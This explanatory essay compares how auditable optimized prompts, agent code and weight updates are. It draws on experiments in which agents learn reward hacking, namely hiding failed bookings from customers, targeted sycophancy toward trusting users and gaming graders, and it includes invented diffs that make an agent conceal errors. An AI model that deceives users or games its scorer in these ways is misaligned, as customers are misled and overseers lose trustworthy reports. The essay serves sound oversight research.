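# Are optimized prompts and agent code easier to audit than weight updates?

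## What an update to an AI agent is made of, and what an audit asks of it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as booking a flight or repairing a program. The software turns some of the model's text into actions (a database search, a payment, an edit to a file), passes the results back to the model and prompts it for the next step. Developers can improve an agent by rewriting the instructions that the model receives before every task, rewriting the surrounding software, or training the model further, which changes the numbers inside it. A program can automate all three kinds of change by proposing a change, measuring whether the agent's score goes up, and keeping the change if it does.

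After an update, someone has to find out what the agent has learned to do and correct it if necessary. Instructions and software are text, so a person can read them, compare them with last week's version and restore the earlier version. A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Text is therefore much easier to audit in some respects, but an audit involves several jobs, and being able to read the text helps considerably more with some than with others.

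### A booking agent that pleases its grader

For example, a travel company's customer-service agent might make bookings through a tool that sometimes fails. Customers see only the agent's reply, so they can't tell when a booking has failed unless the agent says so. After each conversation, a grader, which is a language model playing the customer, scores the reply from 1 to 10, and it gives low scores to replies that admit a failed booking. After enough rounds of optimization, the agent stops admitting failed bookings.

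This is close to a real experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In their booking setting, the tool returned an error, and the instructions for the simulated customer included the line "The user doesn't like errors." Within a few rounds of training, the model began to claim that the booking had gone through, talk the customer out of the trip, or ask for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. The customers were simulated and all of them rated in this exploitable way, so the experiment shows that such ratings can produce this behavior, but not how often they would with real customers.

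This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score instead of doing the task. The proxy reward is the score that the loop optimizes, here the grader's mark, and the true reward is the quality that the company wanted, here customers who know whether they have a ticket. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes Ĵ(π) for the average proxy reward of a system with behavior π and J(π) for its average true reward. The clearest sign of trouble is a step at which Ĵ rises and J falls, but J can also stay flat while Ĵ rises. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from working document-review systems, Wahi (2026) describes a prompt edit that filled every explanation with the grader's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than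 before. Reward hacking can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes, because the score can leave something out. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training a model only on how far it shifted a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior, because the reward did not distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of shifting them.

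### Where the change can sit

In the booking experiment, the new habit went into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it could just as well have gone into text or code. The three invented snippets below show what a reviewer would see in each case.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions placed before every conversation or task that the model handles. An optimized prompt is one that an automated search arrived at by keeping whatever wording scored best; in a reflective prompt optimizer, for instance, a language model reads the results of trial runs and does the rewriting. Notes that the agent saves as memory and reads again later belong here too, since they reach the model in the same way. A change to any of this comes to the reviewer as a text diff, with a minus sign before deleted lines and a plus sign before new ones:

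```diff
  If a booking call returns an error, stay polite.
- Tell the customer that the booking did not go through.
+ Keep the reply warm and confident. Do not dwell on technical problems.
```

The agent program, which engineers also call the scaffold or harness, is the code around the model: it calls the model, gives it tools and memory, and decides what happens next. Here the same habit might look like this:

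```diff
  try:
      result = book(trip)
  except BookingError:
-     result = {"status": "failed"}
+     result = {"status": "pending"}
```

A weight update is a change to the model's numbers. It arrives as a new checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights) or as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train separately and add to a fixed model:

```diff
- booking_adapter_v41    33,554,432 bytes    checksum 9c1e...
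+ booking_adapter_v42    33,554,432 bytes    checksum 47b0...
```

The prompt edit takes ten seconds to read, and a busy reviewer might well approve it, because no line in it is an instruction to deceive anyone. The code edit needs to be reviewed by a programmer, who would want to know what the rest of the program does with a booking marked "pending". A reviewer learns from the adapter notice only that a file has changed.

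### How big a weight update is

Adapters are the small case. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the form now in wide use, and the arithmetic is short. A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of numbers by which it multiplies its input. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that an input x gives the output

h = W₀x + BAx.

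B starts out as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. Suppose W₀ is 4096 × 4096, the example width in *BLoB* (2024), and the adapter has rank 16, so B is 4096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4096. Together they hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, against 16,777,216 in W₀. Each layer of the model has four such matrices in its attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of the input to one another. Adapting all four in each of 32 layers takes 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, which happens to equal the size of one W₀. *LoRTA* (2024) gives the same count as a general formula, 8·d·r numbers per layer for width d and rank r. A rank of 16 is modest. *PLoRA* (2025) searches ranks from 8 to 128, and at 128 the adapter would hold 134 million numbers.

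Most people could read a long system prompt of 1,500 words in six or seven minutes. Reading the adapter at one number a second would take 194 days without a break, and the reader would learn nothing about bookings. The individual numbers do not even have fixed meanings. For any invertible 16 × 16 matrix M, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A can change every entry while leaving the product BA, and therefore the agent's behavior, unchanged. Teams also commonly merge the adapter into the model before release, storing W₀ + BA as one matrix. A reviewer who compares the checkpoints before and after would then find changes spread across matrices with 2.1 billion entries in total.

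The prompt's shortness makes it look easier to audit than it is, though, because the prompt relies on the model to supply the rest. The words "warm and confident" affect the agent's behavior only through billions of existing weights, which the reviewer can't read any more than the adapter. The 1,500 words are the whole change, but only part of what determines how the agent acts after it.

### What an auditor has to do

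Engineers had rules for controlling changes to important systems long before AI agents existed. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces one from SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It requires organizations to review each proposed change, approve or reject it after considering an analysis of its security and privacy impact, document the decision, and keep the records. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) lists the baseline configuration, change control and impact analysis as separate items in its own standard. NIST, the standards institute behind the catalogue, is adapting it to AI systems, including agents, and to components such as model weights and configuration settings. For an agent that an automated loop keeps improving, it helps to divide the work into five tasks: inspect, predict, review, attribute and roll back.

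Inspecting an update means finding what changed, and it is the part of an audit where text does best. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), which introduced an early method for rewriting prompts automatically, claims that being able to compare instructions before and after rewriting is a distinct advantage over training. From 500 samples, it identified common patterns, such as added hints and requests for an explanation. With weights, subtracting the old file from the new one gives every changed number but no description of the change. Research that tries to describe the change is called model diffing.

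Predicting means saying what the change will do before customers use the agent. For example, an auditor might try to predict whether the line about warmth will lead the agent to hide failed bookings, and if so, whether it will hide all of them or only do so when the customer seems unlikely to check.

Reviewing a change means approving or refusing it, which people regularly do without predicting its effects. The document-review systems in Wahi's field report show how different the two tasks can be. One model diagnosed the agent's failures, another drafted an edit to the prompt, and a third graded the draft against a rubric. A fixed program first ran mechanical checks (for too many edits, too many examples, commands to read files, or a broken output format), and the grading model could not override its refusals. An edit that passed both stages was kept only if the pass rate on the training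 cases did not then fall, because "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave." Over roughly fifty rounds, the system refused or reversed thirteen changes. Six had passed both the mechanical checks and the grading model's review, and then made the agent worse; one took a set of test cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. A careful person might have caught some of the six, and most of the test sets had fewer than twenty cases. Still, a fall that large is hard to attribute to noise, since repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by one case at most.

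Attribution means tracing a behavior back to the change that caused it. If a customer turns up at the airport without a ticket, the company wants to know whether the cause was the prompt edit, the error handler, last month's adapter, or the original model. Causes can also combine. Wahi describes an optimizer that was rewriting the prompt of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model then produced free-form prose that the surrounding program could not parse, and an error-handling branch silently recorded every rating as a 3. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the model's earlier 4s and 5s, so measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop adopted the new prompt. It took a human audit to catch the problem. The new prompt and the old error-handling code had caused it together, so someone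 who looked only at the latest diff would have missed the code's part in it.

Rolling back an agent means returning it to an earlier version. Restoring an old prompt file takes a moment, as does removing an adapter that the team has kept separate. Hu and colleagues point out that a merged adapter can also be removed by subtracting BA from the weights, though this requires that someone still has B and A.

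### Readable, truthful, predictable

A person can read a text without knowing what the agent will do. For the person to know that, the text must also have two other properties, and it can have one without the other.

A text is readable if a person can understand what it means by reading it. Ordinary prompts are readable, and code is readable to a programmer, but weights are not. Some prompts are also unreadable. Gradient-guided discrete search, which uses the model's gradients to swap a prompt's tokens (words or word fragments) one by one, can produce strings that look like noise.

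For an auditor, a text is truthful if it correctly describes what the system does and leaves out nothing that matters. In the booking experiment, the text was readable but not truthful. The assistant's system prompt prohibited giving any ticket details that had not come from a successful tool call, but the trained model claimed successful bookings anyway. Since training changed only the weights, a diff of the prompt would have been empty, and an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the agent had not changed. The vocabulary trick in Wahi's report is less clear-cut. An instruction to use certain terms accurately describes how the answers will read, but the edit contains no explanation of its purpose, so a reviewer who did not know what the grader favored could take it for house style.

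Code does better on this count because the computer executes the same text that the reviewer reads. If the error handler sets the status to "pending", the status will be "pending". This holds only until the program calls the model, because the code doesn't specify what the model will return.

A text is predictable if someone who has read it can foresee its effects on inputs that nobody has tried. Wahi describes a small failure of predictability in an agent that had no tools but kept trying to use them. Adding an instruction not to use tools at the end of the prompt didn't work, because the agent still followed an older, conflicting command higher up. The new instruction worked only after Wahi moved it to the top of its section and marked it as taking priority. A reader could see that the two instructions conflicted, but couldn't tell from the text which one the agent would follow, because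 that depended on the model.

Wahi's framework paper, which has no new experiments with language models, states that "Readability does not make behavior transparent." It also bounds how far a change to an agent can move the gap g = Ĵ − J between proxy and true reward. If the grader's error on any single output always falls within a range of width M, the change can move the gap by at most M√(d/2), where d is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the agent's outputs after the change and before it. With both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 would cap the movement at 0.2. The bound is the same for prompts and weights, but d has to be measured on outputs. The length of a diff is no substitute, because a one-line edit can change behavior much more than a page-long one.

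An update could therefore, in principle, be predictable without being readable, if its behavior had been tested enough. Williams and colleagues give reason for caution about relying on tests, too. Their manipulative models often did no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In a therapy-chat version of the experiment, where as few as 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize those users from notes about their character and kept behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A tester who drew users at random would mostly have seen the good behavior. The best clue to what training would do to the booking assistant was a readable line about disliking errors, which was in the grader's instructions rather than in the agent's prompt or weights.

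## Three views on whether text is easier to audit than weights

All three views accept that people can read a prompt more easily than an adapter, but they differ on what an auditor gains by reading it. Some researchers want developers to store an agent's improvements in instructions and code wherever possible, rather than in the model's weights. Skeptics answer that an auditor can read every word of an update and still not know what the agent will do. Other researchers are building tools that describe weight updates in words. If those tools become reliable, it will matter much less where a developer stores an improvement.

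### Storing improvements as text and code

Christiano (2023) gave an early version of the case for text in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped start a team that evaluates AI agents, defended publishing the results of such evaluations, partly because he saw agents built around language models as "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems." In his view, the worry about AI takeover comes mainly from scaling up black-box optimization, in which developers train one large model for success without knowing how it succeeds. An agent instead gets some of its ability from how people have divided up the work. Each call to the model has a task that a person can understand, and the parts exchange text that a person can read.

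Christiano saw several advantages in this. An agent program such as AutoGPT takes one step at a time, choosing steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable quantity that the agent could exploit. A good agent program also lets a weaker model do the same work, and he considered weaker models less likely to deceive the people training them. Finally, when people understand the parts, they can more easily tell what the whole system is doing and why, and they have more places to intervene.

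He did not claim this for every system made of many model calls. The benefit disappears if each call is only a small part of a larger computation that nobody follows. He was also unsure whether better agents would be good on balance, since they attract investment, which leaves less time to prepare for the risks. His point about measurable goals fits agents that people write by hand, but an automated optimizer needs a score. A loop that rewrites a prompt to raise a grader's score brings back the risk of reward hacking, even though every part of the agent stays readable.

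The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in a 2023 essay that people can understand such agents much as they understand each other. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are agents. Each resident's program keeps a file of what the resident observes, the general conclusions the model draws from this, and a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, sets out to win a local election and spends the day asking neighbors for votes. An auditor who wanted to know why could read Sam's goal and plan in the file, which is written in English.

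Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, which they call personal, from the subpersonal workings of the neural network that writes them. They concede that the network remains as hard to interpret as before. But they argue that human plans also depend on connections between neurons that nobody can read, and investigators still uncover discriminatory hiring by asking people to explain their decisions. A less capable AI system could also read the written plans and stop an agent that was planning something dangerous.

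Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the network might have goals of its own and write innocent-looking plans that serve them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know which answers would help it. They add that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where anyone could read it. The first reply doesn't fit many current agents. For instance, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained had instructions about its own tool calls. The second reply is better, but it covers only schemes that need notes. If training has already given a model the habit of claiming that failed bookings went through, it can do so at every call without storing anything in memory.

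Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, would go further and replace as much of the network as they can with ordinary code. They call the plan "AI safety via pull request", after the proposed code changes that other developers review before they are merged. A language model would write the new AI system one pull request at a time. People and other models would review the code, automatic tests would check each module, and simulations would try out the system before release. Their example is a résumé-scoring program that has learned to penalize signs that an applicant is a woman. In plain code, a developer could find that rule and delete it without retraining, and the version history would show when and why it was added.

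Their best evidence that such a system could perform well is Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it used any deep learning. Its rating rose by more than 700 points over a series of versions while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Their own prototype, a flower recognizer assembled from very small networks for petals, leaves and other parts, was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network. However, they could swap the petal detector for one they had trained separately without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which suggests that reviewers might be able to check and replace parts one at a time.

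Segerie and Gédéon leave open whether complex skills divide into separate parts, whether people would understand the parts, and whether the code would stay maintainable as it grew. They estimate that a person who learned a new concept every minute for twenty years would learn about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as in macOS. They offer this as a sign that the job is finite, but a reviewer who read one line a second without a break would need more than three years to finish. Reading all the numbers in the booking agent's adapter at the same rate would take 194 days. They expect reviewers to need a lot of help from AI, and they consider their argument that the plan is safe weaker than their argument that it could work.

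Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, propose a less drastic approach that keeps the network but stores what it learns outside it. They call this legible learning, which covers any method whose updates people can read, such as prompts or agent programs. They reason that an optimizer that edits only the prompt has nowhere else to put what it discovers. If it finds that flattering the grader raises its score, it has to write an instruction to do so, probably in plain English.

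They compare this with monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is a popular way to catch reward hacking. An auditor sees that reasoning only for tasks that have already come up, so a strategy for rare cases can go unnoticed until such a case arrives. A model can also make a quick decision without writing anything about it. Even when the reasoning reveals an exploit, an auditor can't stop it from happening again by deleting a line of the reasoning. An optimized prompt contains the strategies for all tasks in one document, which an auditor can read once and edit. Biddulph and Carroll concede that some strategies may be hard to put into words. A bad habit that the model had from the start also doesn't have to be written in the prompt to persist.

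Biddulph makes the same argument about memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes long conversations and consults text files of skills, so anyone can read these to see what it has learned. Developers could instead have stored such agents' memories as vectors, lists of numbers that the model uses directly. Biddulph points out that text is easier to debug and easier to keep. When a company replaces its model, the new one can read the old notes but may not be able to use the old vectors.

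Biddulph thinks that text-based memory offers an opportunity similar to the one Korbak describes for reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, and that fewer people are aware of it. Korbak recalls that ten years ago, researchers expected agents to reason in vectors, which would have left overseers with only behavior to judge. Luckily, today's models reason in readable language, but that may not last.

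*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026) turns this into advice for developers of agents that keep learning after release. Using Biddulph's description of Claude Code as a model, it recommends above all memories that people can interpret and updates that they can reverse. It also argues that if text-based memory becomes standard first, developers will build tools around it, share notes between agents, and use the notes to find bugs. Companies would lose these benefits by switching to weight updates, so they would switch only for a large gain in performance.

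According to the same essay, storing memories in words gives auditors only part of what they need. It also matters whether people can see how the agent retrieves a memory, whether they can detach the memories from the model, and whether the agent has to reason about a memory in words before acting on it. An agent with a folder of English notes could do well on storage and badly on the rest, for example if it picked notes through an opaque search and then acted on them without mentioning them.

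Supporters of text-based learning don't expect it to replace training. *Angles of attack* accepts that some knowledge will fit more efficiently into weights, and it reports Steven Byrnes's opposing view that open-ended continual learning is impossible without weight updates. An earlier essay in the same series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), grants that some weight updates may be interpretable. It also mentions a danger that is worse with text. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could copy them to start new agents with the same goals, without having to steal any weights.

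### Why a readable update can still surprise its readers

Wahi's framework paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the fullest statement of the skeptical view. It compares three ways of improving a system's score: training the weights, rewriting persistent text (such as a system prompt or saved memory), and selection. In selection, the system generates several outputs for the same task and returns the one a scorer rates highest. The table below summarizes the comparison.

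| | Weights | Selection | Persistent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method changes | The model's parameters | Which of several outputs the system returns | Instructions, examples or memory |
| What remains afterwards | A checkpoint | The scorer and the selection procedure | A text with a version history |
| What developers usually ration | Computing power, training data, distance from the old model | Outputs per task, cost of ranking them | Computing power, prompt length, edits, examples |
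| What limits the change in behavior | A penalty on distance from the old model | A fixed number of outputs per task | Measuring that distance, or testing behavior |
| What a reviewer can inspect | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The candidate outputs and the choice made | The words added, removed or revised |
| Main caveat | Training may not find every behavior that the model could represent | More outputs can expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can have a large effect |

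Developers usually limit persistent text by capping its length, edits or examples. Wahi calls these caps artifact constraints, and calls a cap on how much the agent's outputs may change a behavioral constraint. A short edit can have a large effect, so meeting an artifact constraint doesn't ensure that the agent meets a behavioral one.

To measure the change in behavior, Wahi uses the divergence that appeared in the bound on the gap between proxy and true reward. Write π₀ for the agent before the change (the base policy) and π for the agent after it. Then

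d(π, π₀) = E_x [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ], where KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here x is a task and y is a possible output. For each task, the sum covers every output the changed agent might give. Each term is the log ratio of the output's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability. E_x averages the sum over the tasks the agent receives. d is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the agent starts to give outputs that it used to give very rarely.

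For example, suppose a prompt edit reduces how often the booking agent admits that a booking failed from 95% of the time to 50%. For failed bookings, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.05), or about 0.83. If 2% of bookings fail and the agent handles the rest as before, d is about 0.017. Now suppose a different edit changes the agent's usual sign-off from "Kind regards" to "Best wishes", so that it uses "Kind regards" 1% of the time instead of 99%. This edit is harmless, but its d is about 4.5, more than 250 times as large.

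Auditors therefore can't treat d as a measure of harm, because the harm a change does depends on which outputs the scorer gets wrong, and d doesn't measure that. Wahi proves this with an example of three equally likely, worthless outputs and a scorer that wrongly gives full marks to the second. One system moves far from this starting point (d = 0.280) by mostly producing the first output, and its average score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another barely moves (d = 0.013) but produces the second output slightly more often, and its undeserved average score rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

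A cap on d is still useful because it limits how much further the score can drift from true quality. If a system picks the best of n outputs, d can't exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever scorer it uses, so picking the best of 16 keeps d below 1.84. Wahi finds no comparable guarantee for prompts. Limiting prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it doesn't give a useful bound on how far the worst one could move the agent.

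Limits on editing only loosely restrict even how much the text changes. A single edit can replace a whole block of instructions, and a cap of three edits per round still allows 150 edits over fifty rounds. Even a short rule can introduce a broad scoring shortcut. A misleading line in a shared prompt also has wider effects than a single bad answer, because the agent applies it to every later task the prompt covers.

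Wahi uses a calculation with five possible outputs to test whether prompts are safer because they can't change a model as freely as training can. A tightly restricted method stands in for prompting and a flexible one for training. The starting system has a true reward of 0.31. When the scorer overrates two outputs that are rare at the start, the prompt stand-in ends with a true reward of 0.60, while the training stand-in ends at 0.40, below a level it reached earlier. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, the prompt stand-in exploits the error too. Its score climbs to 0.87 and its true reward falls to 0.04. The distributions are invented, and Wahi doesn't present the results as evidence about real prompts. The calculation does show that a restriction offers little protection when the exploit is close to what the system already does.

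An edit can also have less effect than its words suggest. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer's account of working with Claude, describes a model that saved a note after each failure saying not to repeat the mistake, and then repeated it. One bug came back five times as the notes accumulated. An auditor who read those notes would have wrongly concluded that the agent had learned to avoid the bug. This is one person's experience with one system, but it is some evidence against the argument that an auditor can check what an agent has learned by reading its memory.

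Even so, Wahi does not recommend weight updates for ease of auditing. According to the framework paper, reviewers can easily spot some problems in a text, such as examples copied from the test set, instructions to use outside tools, or a changed output format. When training teaches a model to exploit its score, the exploit is harder to find by inspection, and the behavior is harder to trace to a particular round of training. But Wahi declines to rank the methods by safety, because a short prompt can state an exploit that training would never have found. For prompts, Wahi advises recording total length, added examples and cumulative changes. The only recommended check on what the agent does is to measure, where possible, how its behavior drifts on a separate set of tasks.

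### Describing weight updates in words

The case for text depends on weights staying unreadable, which some researchers are trying to change. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) work on a method for getting a trained model to describe its own training. They assume that people can't keep up with growing models by inspecting weights or internal activity by hand. But a model already turns its internal representations into language whenever it answers a question, so with some extra training it might be able to report what it has learned.

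Their method builds on work that Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues published earlier in 2026. Researchers first collect many models fine-tuned in different ways from the same checkpoint, along with a written description of what each one learned. They then train a single adapter, the introspector, so that any of these models, with the adapter added, answers the question "What task have you been finetuned on?" with the right description. If this works, an auditor can add the same introspector to a new model from the same family and ask the same question. Boëlle and colleagues call this "train-once, audit-many".

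They don't compare weights with prompts, but if their approach succeeds, an auditor who received the new booking adapter could learn from a sentence or two that it teaches the agent to present failed bookings as successful. In one respect that would be better than a prompt diff, because a good introspector would describe the behavior directly. An auditor who reads the instruction to keep replies warm and confident has to work out what the agent will do with it.

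Boëlle and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far off and call their work a first step. They found the existing method fragile when the audited models were trained differently from the models the introspector learned on, for example with larger adapters or another learning rate. Real audits would routinely involve such differences. The method also needs many trained models with known descriptions, and few exist. Boëlle and colleagues contribute a way to make more of them with little compute, by averaging the weights of two models and combining their descriptions.

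A text diff lists every changed word, so the auditor knows that nothing else in the prompt is new. Even a much better introspector would give an answer that might be wrong or might leave out a second behavior that the same training introduced. The answer would be readable, but someone would still have to check that it was truthful. The descriptions used to train the introspector aren't enough for that check, because the behaviors that worry auditors most are often ones that nobody thought to describe.

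Weight-reading tools could also make legible learning more useful. A reader commenting on Biddulph and Carroll's post about their paper suggested using such tools to find what an optimized prompt leaves out. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a task, give another copy an optimized prompt for the same task, and use interpretability tools to describe how the internal activity of the two differs. They could add anything important they found to the prompt and run the optimizer again. The prompt would gradually become a fuller description of what training teaches, though so far this is only a suggestion.

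### Six questions that evidence could answer

These views lead to different predictions, and researchers can test them. Six questions matter most to someone who has to audit an agent.

1. **Does an optimized prompt state the strategy it produces?** Researchers can let an optimizer exploit a flawed score on purpose and count how often a reader of the finished prompt can name the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments did something close to this, with mostly encouraging results, while the vocabulary trick in Wahi's document-review system is a case in which the purpose of an edit was easy to miss.

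2. **How often does a prompt work for reasons that its wording doesn't explain?** One test is to rewrite the prompt in other words with the same meaning. If the effect disappears, a reader could not have found its cause in the meaning. It also matters whether this happens with ordinary optimizers or only with methods that swap tokens without regard to sense.

3. **Can people review agent programs that machines write?** Researchers can plant known faults in machine-written changes and measure how many of them reviewers find, and how quickly that share drops as the programs get longer. Segerie and Gédéon's plan depends on the answer.

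4. **How accurately can tools describe a weight update that they haven't seen before?** A fair test would use models whose training the researchers know and the tool does not. Some of these models should have learned to hide what they were trained to do.

5. **How much of an agent's behavior do its prompts and code account for?** Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pressed Christiano on this point. Researchers can keep the text and swap the model, then keep the model and swap the text, and see which swap changes the agent more. If most of the behavior comes from the model, an auditor who has read all of the text has still read very little of what matters.

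6. **Does undoing a bad change bring back the old behavior?** Restoring a file is easy, but the agent may have saved notes, produced training data or received further edits while the bad version was running. A team can restore the earlier prompt, program or adapter and then measure d between the restored agent and the original, paying particular attention to the tasks on which the bad version misbehaved.

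## Whether an optimized prompt states the strategy it produces

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with GEPA, a reflective prompt optimizer that several 2026 studies use. Its prompts are usually in plain English and often describe the agent's new strategy explicitly, even when the strategy is to cheat. Some prompts don't describe the strategy, and these exceptions matter to an auditor.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

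Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *GEPA* as an alternative to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They argue that a language model can often learn much more from language than from sparse numerical rewards. For example, a score of 3 out of 10 for a booking agent's reply shows only that the grader disliked it, while the transcript shows that the booking tool returned an error and that the agent mentioned it to the customer.

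For the booking agent, GEPA would work like this:

1. The agent handles a small batch of conversations with the current prompt. GEPA collects everything that happened in each one, including the model's intermediate text, its tool calls and the tools' results.
2. A scoring function rates each conversation. It can add written feedback to the number.
3. A second language model reads the prompt, the transcripts and the scores. It works out in words what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
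4. The agent tries the new version. If the score improves, GEPA keeps the version as a candidate and measures it on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. GEPA picks one of its best candidates to revise next, or combines the lessons of two candidates, and repeats the process until it has used up its budget.

GEPA's name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and the second half refers to how it decides which candidates are best. It keeps a Pareto frontier, which is a set of candidates that excludes any prompt that another prompt matches or beats on every task. Suppose three prompts have these scores:

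| | Simple booking | Change of date | Failed booking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Prompt C | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 |

An optimizer that kept the two best averages would keep A and C and lose B, the only prompt that handles failed bookings well. GEPA keeps A and B, and drops C because A does at least as well on every task. Later it can try to merge A's instructions for ordinary bookings with B's instructions for failed ones.

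The number of evaluation calls allowed for optimizing a prompt varies widely. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) allowed at most 500 and used Gemini 3 Flash both to score the answers and to rewrite the prompt. Other researchers have allowed about 8,000. *GEPA* (2025), a preprint by Agrawal and colleagues, reports that even a few trial runs can often produce a large improvement, and that GEPA beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimizer, by more than 10%.

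This process should produce readable prompts for two reasons. A language model writes every candidate, and language models write ordinary prose unless trained or asked to do otherwise. The agent also never sees the transcripts that the rewriting model learned from, so the prompt itself has to contain what the rewriting model learned. Biddulph and Carroll never got a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they would expect one only if the rewriting model had been trained to produce it. Methods that search token by token, by contrast, can produce gibberish.

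The prompt's history is harder to follow. According to *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA diagnoses a failure and rewrites the prompt in a single step, without recording the cause it identified. An auditor can therefore see the new line but not the reason for it, and the optimizer can't easily detect that it is stuck. Starting from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. VISTA, an optimizer introduced in the same paper, reached 87.57% from the same start. It uses separate agents to propose explanations and to rewrite the prompt, and it labels each explanation.

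Wahi used separate models for diagnosis and editing, because a single model may invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it had already chosen. If a team stored the diagnoses next to the edits, its auditors could check the stated reason for every new line.

### Three tasks that reward cheating

Biddulph and Carroll (revised June 2026) tested whether GEPA's prompts reveal reward hacking. They set up three tasks, each with a deliberate scoring flaw. They used GEPA to write prompts for the tasks and separately trained models on the same tasks with RL.

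Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The scorer gives credit for following the hint if there is one, and for answering correctly if there isn't. A model that scores well has learned to give wrong answers whenever something in the question suggests them.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring the model false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. The model also sees "memories" of earlier conversations, which show whether the user followed AI advice uncritically or checked it. The scorer rewards the model for agreeing with a user's delusions only when the user is trusting. The setup builds on earlier experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out the users it could exploit.

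In Word Chain, the model builds a chain of words in which each neighboring pair belongs to a familiar phrase. For example, ROCK → ROLL → DICE works because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model must then criticize its own chain. The language model that grades the chain also reads this criticism, which may lead it to reject a weak link it would otherwise have accepted. The model being graded gets a better score by insisting that its work is correct, much as the booking agent did by not mentioning errors.

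Biddulph and Carroll measured verbalization by checking whether each optimized prompt described the hacking strategy and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. They did this across a range of hacking rates so that they could compare prompts with models that hacked about as often.

In all three tasks, the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking in "a significant majority of cases", according to Biddulph and Carroll. RL-trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, these models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion. They very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were, and those mentions were much less clear than the prompts.

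Verbalization rates mean different things for prompts and chains of thought, though. One run of GEPA produces one prompt, and if that prompt is among the minority that leave out the hack, rereading it will not help the auditor. An RL-trained model writes new reasoning for every task, so the auditor gets many chances to see the hack mentioned. If the model mentioned its hack in 30% of the conversations where it cheated, an auditor who read ten of those conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, assuming the mentions were independent. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be about 10%. Patchy verbalization in a chain of thought may therefore be enough for an auditor to find the hack, but the very rare admissions in Targeted Sycophancy probably would not be.

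The choice of tasks also favored the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning in writing, such as copying a hint or agreeing with a user. Cheating on a programming task usually takes planning, so it usually shows up in the chain of thought, and prompts would have less of an advantage there. The experiments are good evidence for chat agents that make quick decisions about what to tell people, including the booking agent, but weaker evidence for coding agents.

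Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts only with the reasoning of trained models, not with tools that read the weights. An introspector like the one Boëlle and colleagues are developing might describe the sorting of users even if the model never mentioned it. The result therefore supports choosing prompts over weight updates only when an auditor has to rely on what the model writes.

### A prompt that sorts users by trust

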